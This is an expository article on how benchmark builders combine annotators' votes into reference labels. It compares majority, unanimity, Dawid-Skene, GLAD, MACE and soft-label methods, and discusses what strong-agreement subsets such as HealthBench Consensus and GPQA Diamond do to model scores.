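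Another response is to exclude tied items. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) had experts sort research pitches into four levels of quality and excluded tied pitches because breaking ties at random would have added noise. On the remaining 89 pitches, the experts' majority label matched the study's reference label 41.6% of the time. The experts' Fleiss' kappa was only 0.047.

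A panel of junior researchers in the same study had an even lower kappa of 0.032, but its majority was right on 40.8% of 103 untied pitches. When the analysts repeatedly drew junior panels as small as the expert ones, average accuracy fell to 36.1%. Extra voters seem to have helped even at a kappa close to zero. The comparison is imperfect, though, because it excludes ties, and panels of different sizes tie on different pitches.

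Builders can also accept a plurality, the label with the most votes, even if it has less than half of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian List and Robert Goodin extended Condorcet's result to this rule in 2001. They showed that a very large group will choose the correct label if each voter is more likely to pick it than any other single label. This can hold even when voters are right less than half the time, as long as their mistakes are spread over several wrong labels.

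Plurality voting is risky when some labels are close in meaning. If two of seven annotators label a slide "cluttered layout", two choose "excessive text density" and three choose "no flaw", then "no flaw" wins, although four of the seven saw a problem. Asking first whether the slide has a flaw, and then which one, would give a 4–3 majority for a flaw.

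## What other ways are there to combine the votes?

Dataset builders can modify a plain majority vote by changing how many yes votes are needed to call a slide flawed, how much each annotator's vote counts, or both. The table shows invented votes from five designers, A to E, on whether ten slides are cluttered.

| Slide | Who ticked | Share of ticks | Any vote | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
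| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | 100% | flawed | flawed | flawed |
| 2 | A, B, C | 60% | flawed | flawed | not flawed |
| 3 | A, B, D | 60% | flawed | flawed | not flawed |
| 4 | A, D, E | 60% | flawed | flawed | not flawed |
| 5 | B, C, E | 60% | flawed | flawed | not flawed |
| 6 | A, B | 40% | flawed | not flawed | not flawed |
| 7 | C, D | 40% | flawed | not flawed | not flawed |
| 8 | D, E | 40% | flawed | not flawed | not flawed |
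| 9 | C, E | 40% | flawed | not flawed | not flawed |
| 10 | nobody | 0% | not flawed | not flawed | not flawed |

The same votes give nine flawed slides, five or one, depending on the rule.

### Any vote, the strictest label and unanimity

A single careless annotator can create a false alarm under the any-vote rule or hide a real flaw under unanimity. Which rule produces the fewest errors depends on how the annotators behave. The next table applies all three rules to the two hypothetical panels of three that roughly matched SlideAudit's published figures. The readier annotators tick 60% of real flaws and 6% of boxes where there is no flaw, and the cautious annotators tick 40% and 2%.

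| Rule | Readier: real flaws caught | Readier: "present" labels that are correct | Cautious: real flaws caught | Cautious: "present" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any vote | 94% | 38% | 78% | 77% |
| Majority | 65% | 87% | 35% | 99% |
| Unanimity | 22% | 99% | 6% | over 99% |

When exactly one of the three annotators ticks a box, the chance of a real flaw is 17% with the readier panel and 65% with the cautious one. So compared with a majority vote, the any-vote rule would produce better labels with a cautious panel and much worse labels with a readier one. A builder could find out which case applies by having an expert check a sample of the boxes with a single tick.

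For ordered labels, the equivalent of the any-vote rule is to keep the strictest label that any annotator gave. Some datasets use this rule only for ties. In several of the African-language hate speech datasets studied in *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), an item is labeled "hate" when four annotators split two to two. That makes sense if missing hate speech is the worse error, but it also makes hate speech look more common than random tie-breaking would.

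Builders can also give an item the strictest label that any of its parts received. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* for TRIVIA+, a benchmark of made-up or unsupported statements in chatbot answers. They took a majority vote on each sentence, then gave the whole answer its strictest sentence label. Under this rule, longer answers are more likely to be wrongly flagged. If the vote wrongly flagged 3% of good sentences, and these errors were independent, a ten-sentence answer with nothing wrong in it would be flagged 26% of the time.

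Unanimity is a less common labelling rule. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* counts papers that required unanimity as using majority voting, so its 34% figure for majority voting may include some of them.

### More annotators, discussion and a senior expert

Dataset builders can also collect extra labels only where annotators disagree. In the first round of TRIVIA+, two annotators labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more labelled it. If fewer than three of the four agreed, another two labelled it.

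Like a tie-breaker, this saves money but can't catch an error that the first two annotators share. Chen and colleagues found that, after training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. If mistakes were independent and there were two equally common labels, the second figure should have been about 92%, and higher with more labels. The annotators were probably making mistakes on some of the same sentences. About one in nine of the agreed labels was wrong, and the procedure would not have sent any of those to a third person.

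A senior expert can settle disputes instead. Under the equal-accuracy model with two equally common labels, a two-to-one majority is only as accurate as one annotator, because two of the votes cancel out. If each annotator is right 75% of the time, a senior who is right on 85% of the disputed items would raise overall accuracy from 84% to 90%. But the panel would split on 56% of items, so the senior would decide more than half of the labels. On questions of taste, the labels would lean towards the senior's taste, and an evaluated model might score well only because it shares that taste.

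Discussion lets people correct a misreading or point out something a colleague missed. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two education experts who labelled what tutors said in maths lessons. Each week they labelled new remarks separately, discussed their differences until they agreed, and clarified the written rules. They set aside cases they couldn't resolve and returned to them later. This produced 4,032 agreed labels in six months. The experts did not revisit agreed labels as the rules changed, so some early labels may follow older rules.

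Agreement measured after such a discussion is 100% by design. Kappa is meant to measure how often separate judgments match, but after a discussion one person's label is partly a response to the other's. Two experts who agreed on 70% of slides beforehand would have a kappa of 1 afterwards, even if the junior one gave way every time. Discussion favours whoever is more senior or more persistent, and the final labels don't show how often that happened. Independent agreement can only be measured from the votes cast before the discussion. Even those votes can make the written instructions look clearer than they are if the same pair has been meeting for months, since they may share understandings that a newcomer with only the instructions would not have.

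### Dawid and Skene's error tables

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), Dawid and Skene proposed estimating the correct labels and the annotators' reliability together, without an answer key. Their method gives each annotator an error table with the probability of each answer for each true label. For a yes-or-no flaw, the table shows how often the annotator ticks slides that have the flaw and how often they tick slides that don't. Someone who ticks every slide scores 100% on both, so their ticks carry no information about which slides have the flaw.

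The method usually starts from the majority labels and alternates between two steps. Let $y_{ir}$ be annotator $r$'s answer on item $i$, and let $\gamma_{ic}$ be the current estimate of the chance that item $i$'s true label is $c$. The first step uses these chances to estimate how common each label is, $\mu_c$, and how often annotator $r$ answers $o$ when the truth is $c$, $\pi_r[c,o]$:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \gamma_{ic}, \qquad \pi_r[c,o] = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{ic}\,[y_{ir}=o]}{\sum_i \gamma_{ic}}$$

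The sums for $\pi_r$ cover only the items that annotator $r$ labelled. The second step uses the error tables to revise the chances for every item:

$$\gamma_{ic} = \frac{\mu_c \prod_r \pi_r[c,y_{ir}]}{\sum_{c'} \mu_{c'} \prod_r \pi_r[c',y_{ir}]}$$

The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. The method multiplies the annotators' chances together, which assumes that their mistakes are independent once the true label is known. It also assumes that each error table is the same for easy and hard items.

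#### One round on the ten slides

The majority vote labels slides 1 to 5 as flawed and slides 6 to 10 as not flawed. Counting each designer's ticks in the two groups gives these error tables:

| Designer | Ticks on "flawed" slides | Ticks on "not flawed" slides |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, each | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| C, D and E, each | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

A tick from A or B is four times as likely on a flawed slide as on a clean one, so it multiplies the odds of a flaw by 4. A missing tick from C, D or E multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. Half of the slides currently count as flawed, so the odds start at 1. On slide 6, A and B ticked and the other three did not:

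$$1 \times 4 \times 4 \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{128}{27} \approx 4.7$$

Odds of 4.7 to 1 mean an 83% chance of a flaw. The two reliable designers outvote the three less reliable ones, so slide 6 changes from "not flawed" to "flawed". Slides 7, 8 and 9 also have two ticks each, but from the less reliable designers, so their chance of a flaw is only 9%.

A second round raises slide 6 to 97% and lowers slides 4 and 5, which three of the five designers ticked, to 49%. E's estimated tick rates become 46% on flawed slides and 54% on clean ones, so the method now treats a tick from E as weak evidence that a slide is clean. Ten slides are far too few to justify that conclusion. The example also assumes that A and B are right, but the method shows only that their answers fit the overall pattern better.

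### GLAD and MACE

GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, also allows items to differ in difficulty. The chance that annotator $r$ labels item $i$ correctly is

$$\sigma(\theta_r e^{b_i}), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\theta_r$ is the annotator's ability and $e^{b_i}$ is how easy the item is. An annotator with an ability of 1 would be right 88% of the time on an item with an ease of 2 and 62% of the time on one with an ease of 0.5. With an ability of zero, the chance is 50% on every item.

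MACE, from Hovy and colleagues (2013), assumes that an annotator either gives the true label or ignores the item and answers from habit. If someone ignores 40% of slides and ticks a tenth of those, they will tick 64% of real flaws and 4% of clean slides. Hovy and colleagues call the habitual answers spam, and MACE is good at finding annotators who leave every box empty or tick at random. But it cannot represent an annotator who looked carefully and disagreed.

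### Do these models beat a plain majority?

Accounting for reliability helps most when annotators differ a lot and the model's assumptions fit. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives one example where it helps and one where it fails. When a few experts are mixed with many people who answer at random, Dawid and Skene's method can find the experts, while in a majority vote the random answers outweigh theirs. But if each annotator is expert in only one type of item, the method can give the most weight to specialists in one type and then mislabel the other. A design panel with specialists in colour and in layout might have this problem if one error table covered both kinds of flaw.

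*If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) cites a survey of 17 methods that found Dawid and Skene's method generally reliable. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) compared majority voting, Dawid-Skene, GLAD, MACE and several models from educational testing on six datasets with known answers. The educational-testing models had the best F1 on four of the six, but only by small margins over the next-best method. Dawid-Skene did well on photographs of lookalike animals, where its error tables could record which species each person confused. On a set of everyday images with about 51 labels each, majority voting was right 99.2% of the time, which left other methods almost nothing to improve.

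On the animal photographs, the testing models beat the majority vote even with few labels per image. But each of the 20 annotators had labelled about 2,600 images, which was plenty for learning their habits. Each SlideAudit annotator labelled 50 slides, of which about eight would have the most common flaw. Most annotators would see no examples of the rarest flaw, so a separate error table for each person and flaw would be mostly guesswork.

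Weighting the votes makes little difference when annotators are similarly skilled. He and colleagues had six language models label the tutoring remarks and combined their answers in eight ways, including majority voting, Dawid-Skene, GLAD and MACE. The choice of method had little effect on accuracy with the better sets of written rules and a larger effect with the weaker ones. AI-CROWD uses a plain majority partly because earlier studies found that it outperformed Dawid-Skene and GLAD with 10 to 20 fairly good annotators, where the complex models can fit noise.

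#### StableVal and the ranking of systems

A benchmark's users often care less about single labels than about which system ranks first. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the probabilities that Dawid-Skene produces instead of rounding them to one label. A partly correct answer is worth half a point, so an answer with a 70% chance of being correct and a 30% chance of being partly correct earns 0.85. A system's score is its average credit across answers. To test stability, Bonagiri and colleagues repeatedly removed some annotators at random and checked how much the ranking changed.

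In simulations with known answers, they measured the squared error of the systems' scores, shown here in thousandths:

| Simulated setting | Majority | Dawid-Skene | StableVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 labels per item | 4.78 | 3.59 | 5.71 |
| 5 labels per item | 2.62 | 1.56 | 2.36 |
| 9 labels per item | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 40% of annotators adversarial | 8.42 | 3.47 | 5.54 |

Bonagiri and colleagues write that StableVal consistently has a lower error than majority voting, but its error was higher with three labels per item, the usual number in design datasets. All three methods ranked the systems with at least 96.9% accuracy in every setting.

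StableVal's rankings varied least on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between answers from six older chatbots. The standard deviation of a chatbot's rank averaged 0.197 for StableVal, 0.223 for Dawid-Skene and 0.259 for majority vote. With all the annotators included, StableVal and majority vote put the chatbots in the same order, although one chatbot's score rose from 0.478 to 0.622. The data is also an awkward test of disagreement because Bonagiri and colleagues turned each win into "correct" and each loss into "incorrect", so an answer that beat a weak rival and lost to a strong one would look as if people disagreed about it.

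#### A medical example

The choice of method changed the ranking of systems in StableVal's smallest dataset, which contains summaries of medical research. Two expert annotators scored 39 summaries by six systems from 0 to 2 on population, intervention, outcome and fluency. Bonagiri and colleagues averaged these scores and converted the averages to grades of low, medium or high quality. The two annotators gave the same grade to 69.2% of the summaries.

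| System | Summaries | Majority | Dawid-Skene | StableVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPNXTA | 6 | 0.750 | 0.833 | 0.787 |
| VNCH8M | 5 | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.848 |
| PX7SGV | 8 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.691 |
| AQ85CE | 4 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| JB6Z8F | 8 | 0.562 | 0.688 | 0.653 |
| 8FWF5T | 8 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.547 |

SPNXTA came first under majority voting and VNCH8M under the other two methods. Five of the six systems changed rank between majority voting and StableVal. VNCH8M's gain of 0.2 under Dawid-Skene equals one point in total across its five summaries, the same as if one summary had moved from low to high.

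There is little reason to trust the new order more. When two annotators disagree, there is no majority, and the data can't show which of them is more reliable. Two people using three grades can produce nine combinations, whose frequencies provide eight independent numbers. Dawid-Skene has to estimate 14 numbers, two for how common the grades are and six for each annotator's error table, so its estimates depend partly on the starting point and built-in assumptions. StableVal's ranking was also the least steady of the three here. The example shows how fragile a medical ranking can be with so few summaries and annotators, but not which system writes the best summaries.

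### When a minority taste looks like error

These models score annotators by how well their labels match their peers', which *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes as "a popularity contest for labels". This is reasonable when everyone is looking for the same answer, but on matters of taste it can make a careful annotator with an unusual view look incompetent.

Suppose most of a panel likes sparse slides, but one designer is comfortable with dense ones. She ticks "cluttered" on 30% of the slides that the others find cluttered and on 5% of the rest. Under Dawid-Skene, a missing tick from her multiplies the odds that a slide is cluttered by 0.70/0.95, or 0.74, so it has little effect. A missing tick from a colleague who ticks 90% of the cluttered slides and 5% of the rest would multiply the odds by 0.11. Dawid-Skene therefore gives her vote little weight on the slides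 where her taste differs from the panel's, whereas a plain majority vote would count it as much as anyone else's.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated this problem with 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in another. The groups held opposite views on some items, and each item received five labels. As the share of divisive items grew, majority voting, Dawid-Skene, MACE and two related methods still recovered the larger group's views but increasingly lost the smaller group's. MACE's competence estimates correlated at only 0.58 with the annotators' true competence, so a dataset builder who used them to dismiss people might remove good annotators. TRIVIA+ dropped several annotators based on Dawid-Skene scores, which is easier to defend because checking the source text usually settles whether it supports a sentence.

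### Keeping the disagreement

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) describes a shift in research from learning one consensus label to modelling the disagreement. The simplest way to do this is with a soft label, which records the share of votes for each answer. If 60% of designers call a slide cluttered, the label is 60% yes and 40% no, and a model scores better the closer its probabilities are to these shares.

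There are several ways to measure closeness. For reference shares $s_j$ and model probabilities $q_j$, the Manhattan distance is $\sum_j |q_j-s_j|$ and the squared distance is $\sum_j (q_j-s_j)^2$. When the reference is one certain answer, the squared distance is known as the Brier score. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, $m=(q+s)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_j s_j\log_2\frac{s_j}{m_j}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_j q_j\log_2\frac{q_j}{m_j}$$

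It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The table scores three possible answers to the 60–40 slide.

| Model's probability of "cluttered" | Against the majority label | Manhattan | Squared | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | right | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 40% | wrong | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The model that predicts 40% is wrong by the majority label, but its prediction is closer to the designers' votes than that of the model that predicts 90%. Soft labels reward a model for predicting that people will disagree about a slide. They also reward it for reproducing careless votes, since the share of votes doesn't show why people disagreed. Collecting more votes won't necessarily resolve the disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research in which people judged whether one sentence follows from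 another, and their disagreement persisted as more ratings were collected.

#### Clusters of like-minded annotators

A 60–40 split could mean that everyone is unsure or that two camps disagree. Belay and colleagues look for such camps using only the annotators' answers. They calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair of annotators on the items both labelled, group those who agree most, and take a majority vote within each group. A model then learns to predict each group's label.

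They tested this on 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. Clusters could form in only 15 of the datasets, because in the others the same few people had labelled everything and each counted as a separate cluster. A cluster-based model had the best score in 13 of the 15, ahead of models trained on the majority label or on individual annotators.

However, the gains are hard to interpret. Macro F1 on sentiment rose from 23.5 to 71.8 in Nigerian Pidgin and from 26.5 to 66.3 in Mozambican Portuguese. But the starting scores are almost exactly what a model would get by always giving the most common label, so the majority-trained models seem to have learned nothing in these two cases. Belay and colleagues also combined the clusters' predictions by majority vote and scored them against majority labels, so their results are evidence that clusters can help predict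 the majority, but not that the clusters represent minority views correctly.

#### A separate reference for each group or person

NUTMEG, Ivey and colleagues' method, keeps a separate reference label for each group. The builder has to specify each annotator's group, for example by age or profession. Like MACE, NUTMEG estimates how often each person answers carelessly, but it compares them with their own group. In the simulations, its competence estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values.

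Recovering a small group's views takes many more labels per item. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its views with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, even 15 labels per item were not enough to match that. With five randomly chosen annotators, 59% of items would have nobody from the 10% group. It is cheaper to deliberately recruit people from each group than to keep adding random annotators.

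On real data, NUTMEG's labels helped models predict how different demographic groups would rate politeness, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suspect that views on offensiveness varied mostly within the groups. NUTMEG assumes one correct label per group, so a designer who disagrees with her own group still looks careless. Using separate reference labels for each person avoids this. DesignPref's personal models are one attempt at this, but the models need hundreds of judgments from each person.

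### The case for one label

Some products need a yes-or-no decision even when people disagree, such as whether to show a warning on a slide or remove a post. A benchmark for such a product can reasonably test that decision. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a flaw is four times as bad as a false alarm, a slide checker should warn whenever the chance of a flaw is above 20%. When a rule has detailed criteria, much of the disagreement may also be error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends resolving disagreement that comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and keeping it when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

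Small panels are another reason to be careful with soft labels. Three votes can only give shares of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If 60% of all designers find a slide cluttered, a panel of three will be unanimous 28% of the time, and about a quarter of those unanimous votes will be for "not cluttered". A model that correctly predicted a 60% share would have an average Manhattan distance of 0.46 from the panel's shares, from sampling alone. Measuring the share to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 92 designers per slide.

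Averaging over many slides makes comparisons between models more reliable, but it can't recover the true split on any one slide. A dataset builder can publish one label for scoring alongside every annotator's vote, so others can combine the votes differently.

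## What happens when a benchmark keeps only the items on which experts agree?

Most ways of combining votes give every item a reference label, even when the annotators were split. Dataset builders can also single out a strong-agreement subset, which contains the items or labels on which all or nearly all annotators agreed. They use these subsets to flag the most trustworthy labels, drop items that split people, check a model judge (a model that grades outputs in place of a person), and report separate scores for different levels of agreement. All four uses rely on a unanimous vote being good evidence that the label is right.

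### What a unanimous vote proves

Three annotators who guess between two equally likely labels will all agree by chance 25% of the time. The table compares guessing with the equal-accuracy model at a kappa of 0.25, where each annotator independently picks the true label 75% of the time.

| Annotators | Unanimous if everyone guesses | Unanimous at kappa 0.25 | Unanimous labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
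| 2 | 50% | 63% | 90% |
| 3 | 25% | 44% | 96% |
| 5 | 6% | 24% | over 99% |

In this model, unanimous labels from three annotators are right 96% of the time and two-to-one labels 75% of the time. But every item is equally hard, so chance alone decides which ones get a unanimous vote. If a second panel of three labelled the unanimous items again, it would unanimously choose the same label for only 41% of them.

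Unanimous labels are less trustworthy when annotators share a mistake. In the earlier example, where annotators share a preference for sparse slides, their kappa of 0.41 would suggest that about 1% of the unanimous labels are wrong. In fact, 10% are wrong, nearly all on slides where that preference misleads annotators.

On matters of taste, a panel can vote unanimously by chance. In the earlier dataset where everyone agreed on a quarter of the designs and split evenly on the rest, 43% of the unanimous votes by panels of three would be on the evenly split designs.

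When a flaw is rare, three ticks are strong evidence that it is present, much stronger than three blanks are that it is absent. If three people each ticked a flaw at random on 10% of slides, all three would tick a given slide 0.1% of the time and leave it blank 73% of the time. SlideAudit's strong-agreement flag marks only unanimous ticks, so the labels it marks are the more trustworthy ones.

If a benchmark keeps every unanimous label, including unanimous blanks, most of the real flaws left in it can be labelled "absent". With the cautious annotators in the earlier SlideAudit example, all three would tick only 6% of the real flaws, and all three would miss 22%. The benchmark would then have more than three real flaws labelled "absent" for each one labelled "present".

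### Flagging agreed criteria: HealthBench

HealthBench is an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, developed with 262 physicians. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to an open-source version, reports that physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for good and bad answers. A model judge decides which criteria each answer meets. Thirty-four standard criteria recur across conversations and cover critical behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed, such as referring emergencies to urgent care. OpenAI describes the subset based on these criteria, HealthBench Consensus, as "validated by 2+ physicians". According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), it contains the 3,671 conversations (73%) with at least one positive consensus criterion.

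OpenAI kept the full benchmark, so the same models have scores on both versions. These are five of the seven models in its comparison, all from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Full HealthBench | HealthBench Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 67.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 64.1% | 96.5% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 92.8% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 88.7% |

The gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 35 percentage points to 8, and a different model comes first. Agreement among physicians only partly explains this. The full version has about ten criteria per conversation, many of them about completeness, while the consensus version checks a few essential behaviours. Even so, someone who saw only the right-hand column could easily conclude that GPT-4o was nearly as good as GPT-5-thinking at answering health questions.

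The physicians agreed on which behaviours matter, but they can still disagree about whether a particular answer shows them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, all using the 34 consensus criteria. Each case paired one answer with one criterion, and the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They marked the criterion as met in 77% of judgments, so chance agreement was about 65% and kappa works out at roughly 0.37. That is well above chance but only "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale.

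*RubricsTree* (2026), which uses HealthBench Consensus to train a health assistant, calls the consensus criteria "deterministic, unambiguous, and agreed upon across raters". This overstates the physicians' agreement, because they can all want an answer to recommend emergency care and still disagree about whether "see a doctor soon" is urgent enough.

The score also depends on how the criteria are applied, and choosing criteria that experts endorse did not make the results easy to reproduce. When Inspect Evals ran three models on 250 consensus conversations, it found error rates of 19% to 22%, compared with 8% to 12% originally. It used GPT-4o mini as the judge and had to test a later version of one model. The judge may not be the main cause of the gap, because Inspect Evals tried three judges against the physicians' verdicts and found no significant difference between them.

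### Dropping the items that split people

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tests how well model judges predict which of two AI outputs people prefer. For three tasks (creating images, editing images and mixing text with images), three professional annotators rated each pair on a seven-point scale from preferring one output to preferring the other. To exclude split items, Hu and colleagues removed a pair if the ratings were more than four points apart, if their average was between 3.0 and 4.0, or if the majority vote was a tie. About half of the 5,900 pairs remained, 1,000 for each task.

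This rule does not require unanimity. Ratings of 2, 6 and 6 are only four points apart, so the pair stays even though one annotator clearly preferred the other output. If the scale runs from 1 to 7, with a midpoint of 4, the rule also treats equally weak preferences differently, removing a pair with an average rating of 3.5 but not one averaging 4.5. The benchmark's fourth task, reasoning about images, has a stricter rule, which required all three annotators to find the preferred answer's reasoning free of major errors.

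Annotators agreed 95.6% of the time on the pairs that remained in the first three tasks. Across all four tasks, the best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, was right 76.3% of the time, and GPT-5 was right 72.2%. Hu and colleagues compare these scores with more than 90% for humans, but their filters widened the gap. Removing the pairs on which annotators disagreed raised human agreement. For the first three tasks, Hu and colleagues also had nine models judge every pair twice, and discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the 18 verdicts matched. This probably removed the pairs that were easiest for those models, all of which were later tested on the benchmark.

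Removing easy pairs makes sense for ranking judges, since a pair that every model gets right doesn't distinguish between them. It also keeps obvious cases from filling the subset. But it makes the gap of about 20 points a poor estimate of how far models lag behind people on ordinary pairs.

Scores on the filtered pairs do seem to predict how well a judge chooses between outputs on other benchmarks. Hu and colleagues had seven judges pick the best of eight outputs on four other benchmarks, and the quality of their picks correlated above 0.8 with their scores on the filtered pairs on every task. When GPT-5 picked from GPT-4o's outputs, GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of visual reasoning problems rose from 32% to 45%.

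#### GPQA Diamond

A subset with strong expert agreement can also be difficult. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes its Diamond subset as the 198 questions (44%) that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-expert validators got wrong. The builders also accepted some questions that one expert answered correctly and the other got wrong through a demonstrable mistake.

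Agreement is better evidence here than in a yes-or-no vote between two people, because both experts had to match a third person's answer. If they guessed among the four options, both would match it only 6% of the time. The rule about non-experts keeps out questions that are easy to look up. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out. In *VeRA* (2026), 16 more recent models averaged 79.3%.

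The expert validators' results can't serve as a human baseline for Diamond. These experts got nearly all of its questions right because the builders selected questions they had answered correctly. Before any filtering, experts were right 65% of the time. A fair baseline would need experts who had no part in choosing the questions.

The same applies to any subset chosen by unanimous vote. By construction, the original annotators match its labels 100% of the time and their kappa is 1. Under the equal-accuracy model at a kappa of 0.25, a new annotator would match the unanimous labels of three others only 73% of the time. A model that scored 80% would look much worse than people, even though it matched the labels more often than a typical new annotator would.

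### Checking a model judge where two designers agree

In *Design Anything, Design at Scale*, Ren, Feng and colleagues (2026) used items on which experts agreed to decide whether model judges were good enough to score a benchmark. Their system, Design Anything, guides an AI agent through projects that can require up to 24 files. One judge decides whether two images show the same object, character, logo or space. Another scores whether a set of outputs follows shared visual rules, such as a common palette. Two professional designers independently labelled a sample for each judge, and the researchers compared the judge with the designers only where the designers agreed.

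| | Same subject in two images | Consistent visual rules |
|---|---|---|
| Items analysed | 103 | 112 |
| Items on which the designers agreed | 99 (96.1%) | 104 (92.9%) |
| Kappa between the designers | 0.931 | 0.893 |
| Judge's agreement on those items | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Kappa between judge and designers on those items | 0.887 | 0.885 |

To qualify, a judge needed a kappa of at least 0.60 and 85% agreement, and both judges passed easily. Leaving out the split items, on which the two designers disagreed, made little difference for the image judge. On each of the four split pairs, it had to match one designer and not the other, so its agreement with a single designer averaged 92.2% over all 103 pairs. The consistency judge could match at most one designer on each split item, so its average over all 112 items was between 85.7% and 89.3%. It would still pass the agreement threshold, but possibly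 by only 0.7 percentage points.

Keeping only the agreed items would inflate a judge's score much more on a question of taste. In DesignPref, two designers chose the same app screen only 62.4% of the time, so this filter would discard more than a third of the data. A judge that matched the designers on 90% of the agreed pairs would match a single designer on only 75% of all pairs, on average.

Ren and colleagues also checked whether the judges' errors favoured their own system, which an agreement figure can't show. The image judge overstated how often two images showed the same subject, by 2.9 percentage points for both Design Anything and a rival called OpenDesign, and by 14.3 for another called JarvisHub. On a 100-point scale, the consistency judge gave Design Anything 9.2 points less than the designers did, and gave the two rivals about 2 points more. Neither judge favoured Design Anything,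 although these figures rest on only six errors by the image judge and eight by the consistency judge.

These checks covered questions on which designers rarely disagree. A separate model judge scored aesthetics and technical quality, but Ren and colleagues did not calibrate it against designers on these outputs. A judge's ability to tell whether two logos match is weak evidence that a model can tell whether a logo is good. To measure overall preference, Ren and colleagues had 12 designers make 1,019 comparisons between complete sets of work.

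### Reporting scores by level of agreement

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, kept the items on which annotators disagreed and reported how well a model judge performed at each level of agreement. Their dataset, UPHELD, contains conversations by professional writers. At each turn, five annotators compared the writer's next message with one from a model, rating how similar the two were in content and style and whether the model's message was a reasonable reply. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.33, and all five annotators agreed on about 25% of the items.

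| Annotators who chose the winning label | Human agreement with that label | Judge answering yes or no | Judge using a 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.47 | 0.755 | 0.34 |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The human column mostly follows from the grouping. Human agreement has to be 1.00 when all five annotators agree, and between 0.6 and 0.8 when three or four do. The judge's columns are more informative. If Subasic and colleagues had published only the bottom row, readers would have seen a score of 0.93 without learning that the judge did much worse on the other three quarters of the data.

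Subasic and colleagues conclude that disagreement among people is a valid measure of how difficult an item is. Difficulty is probably part of the explanation, but more accurate labels on the unanimous items could produce the same pattern. Suppose all items are equally difficult, three annotators are each right 75% of the time, and a judge is right 90% of the time however the annotators voted. The judge would still match 87% of the unanimous labels but only 70% of the two-to-one labels, because more of the two-to-one labels are wrong.

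There is good evidence that some of UPHELD's agreed items were easy, though. Annotators agreed most on the random replies and the rephrased versions of the writer's own message that Subasic and colleagues had added as test messages. Most people could easily say how similar these are to the original.

Simple measures of text overlap also track human ratings much more closely on agreed items. The correlation between ROUGE-L and people's content ratings rose from 0.33 on all items to 0.68 on those with full agreement, even though ROUGE-L only measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. A model judge that does well on the agreed items may therefore be detecting little more than obvious matches and mismatches.

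### What the selection leaves out

Dropping items on which experts disagree can change how common each label is. In the earlier example, three of the ten designs had a flaw, but only one of the five unanimous designs did, so keeping only those five lowers the share of flawed designs from 30% to 20%.

Keeping only the items on which experts agree can change how common flaws are in a benchmark, and so change a model's score even if the model behaves the same. Suppose a model finds 80% of flawed designs and wrongly reports flaws in 10% of the rest. Its expected F1 is about 0.79 when 30% of designs are flawed and 0.73 when 20% are. The effect would be larger in a dataset like SlideAudit, where flaws are rare. In two hypothetical cases consistent with SlideAudit's published figures, keeping only unanimous labels would lower the share of "present" labels from about 7% to between 1.6% and 2.8%.

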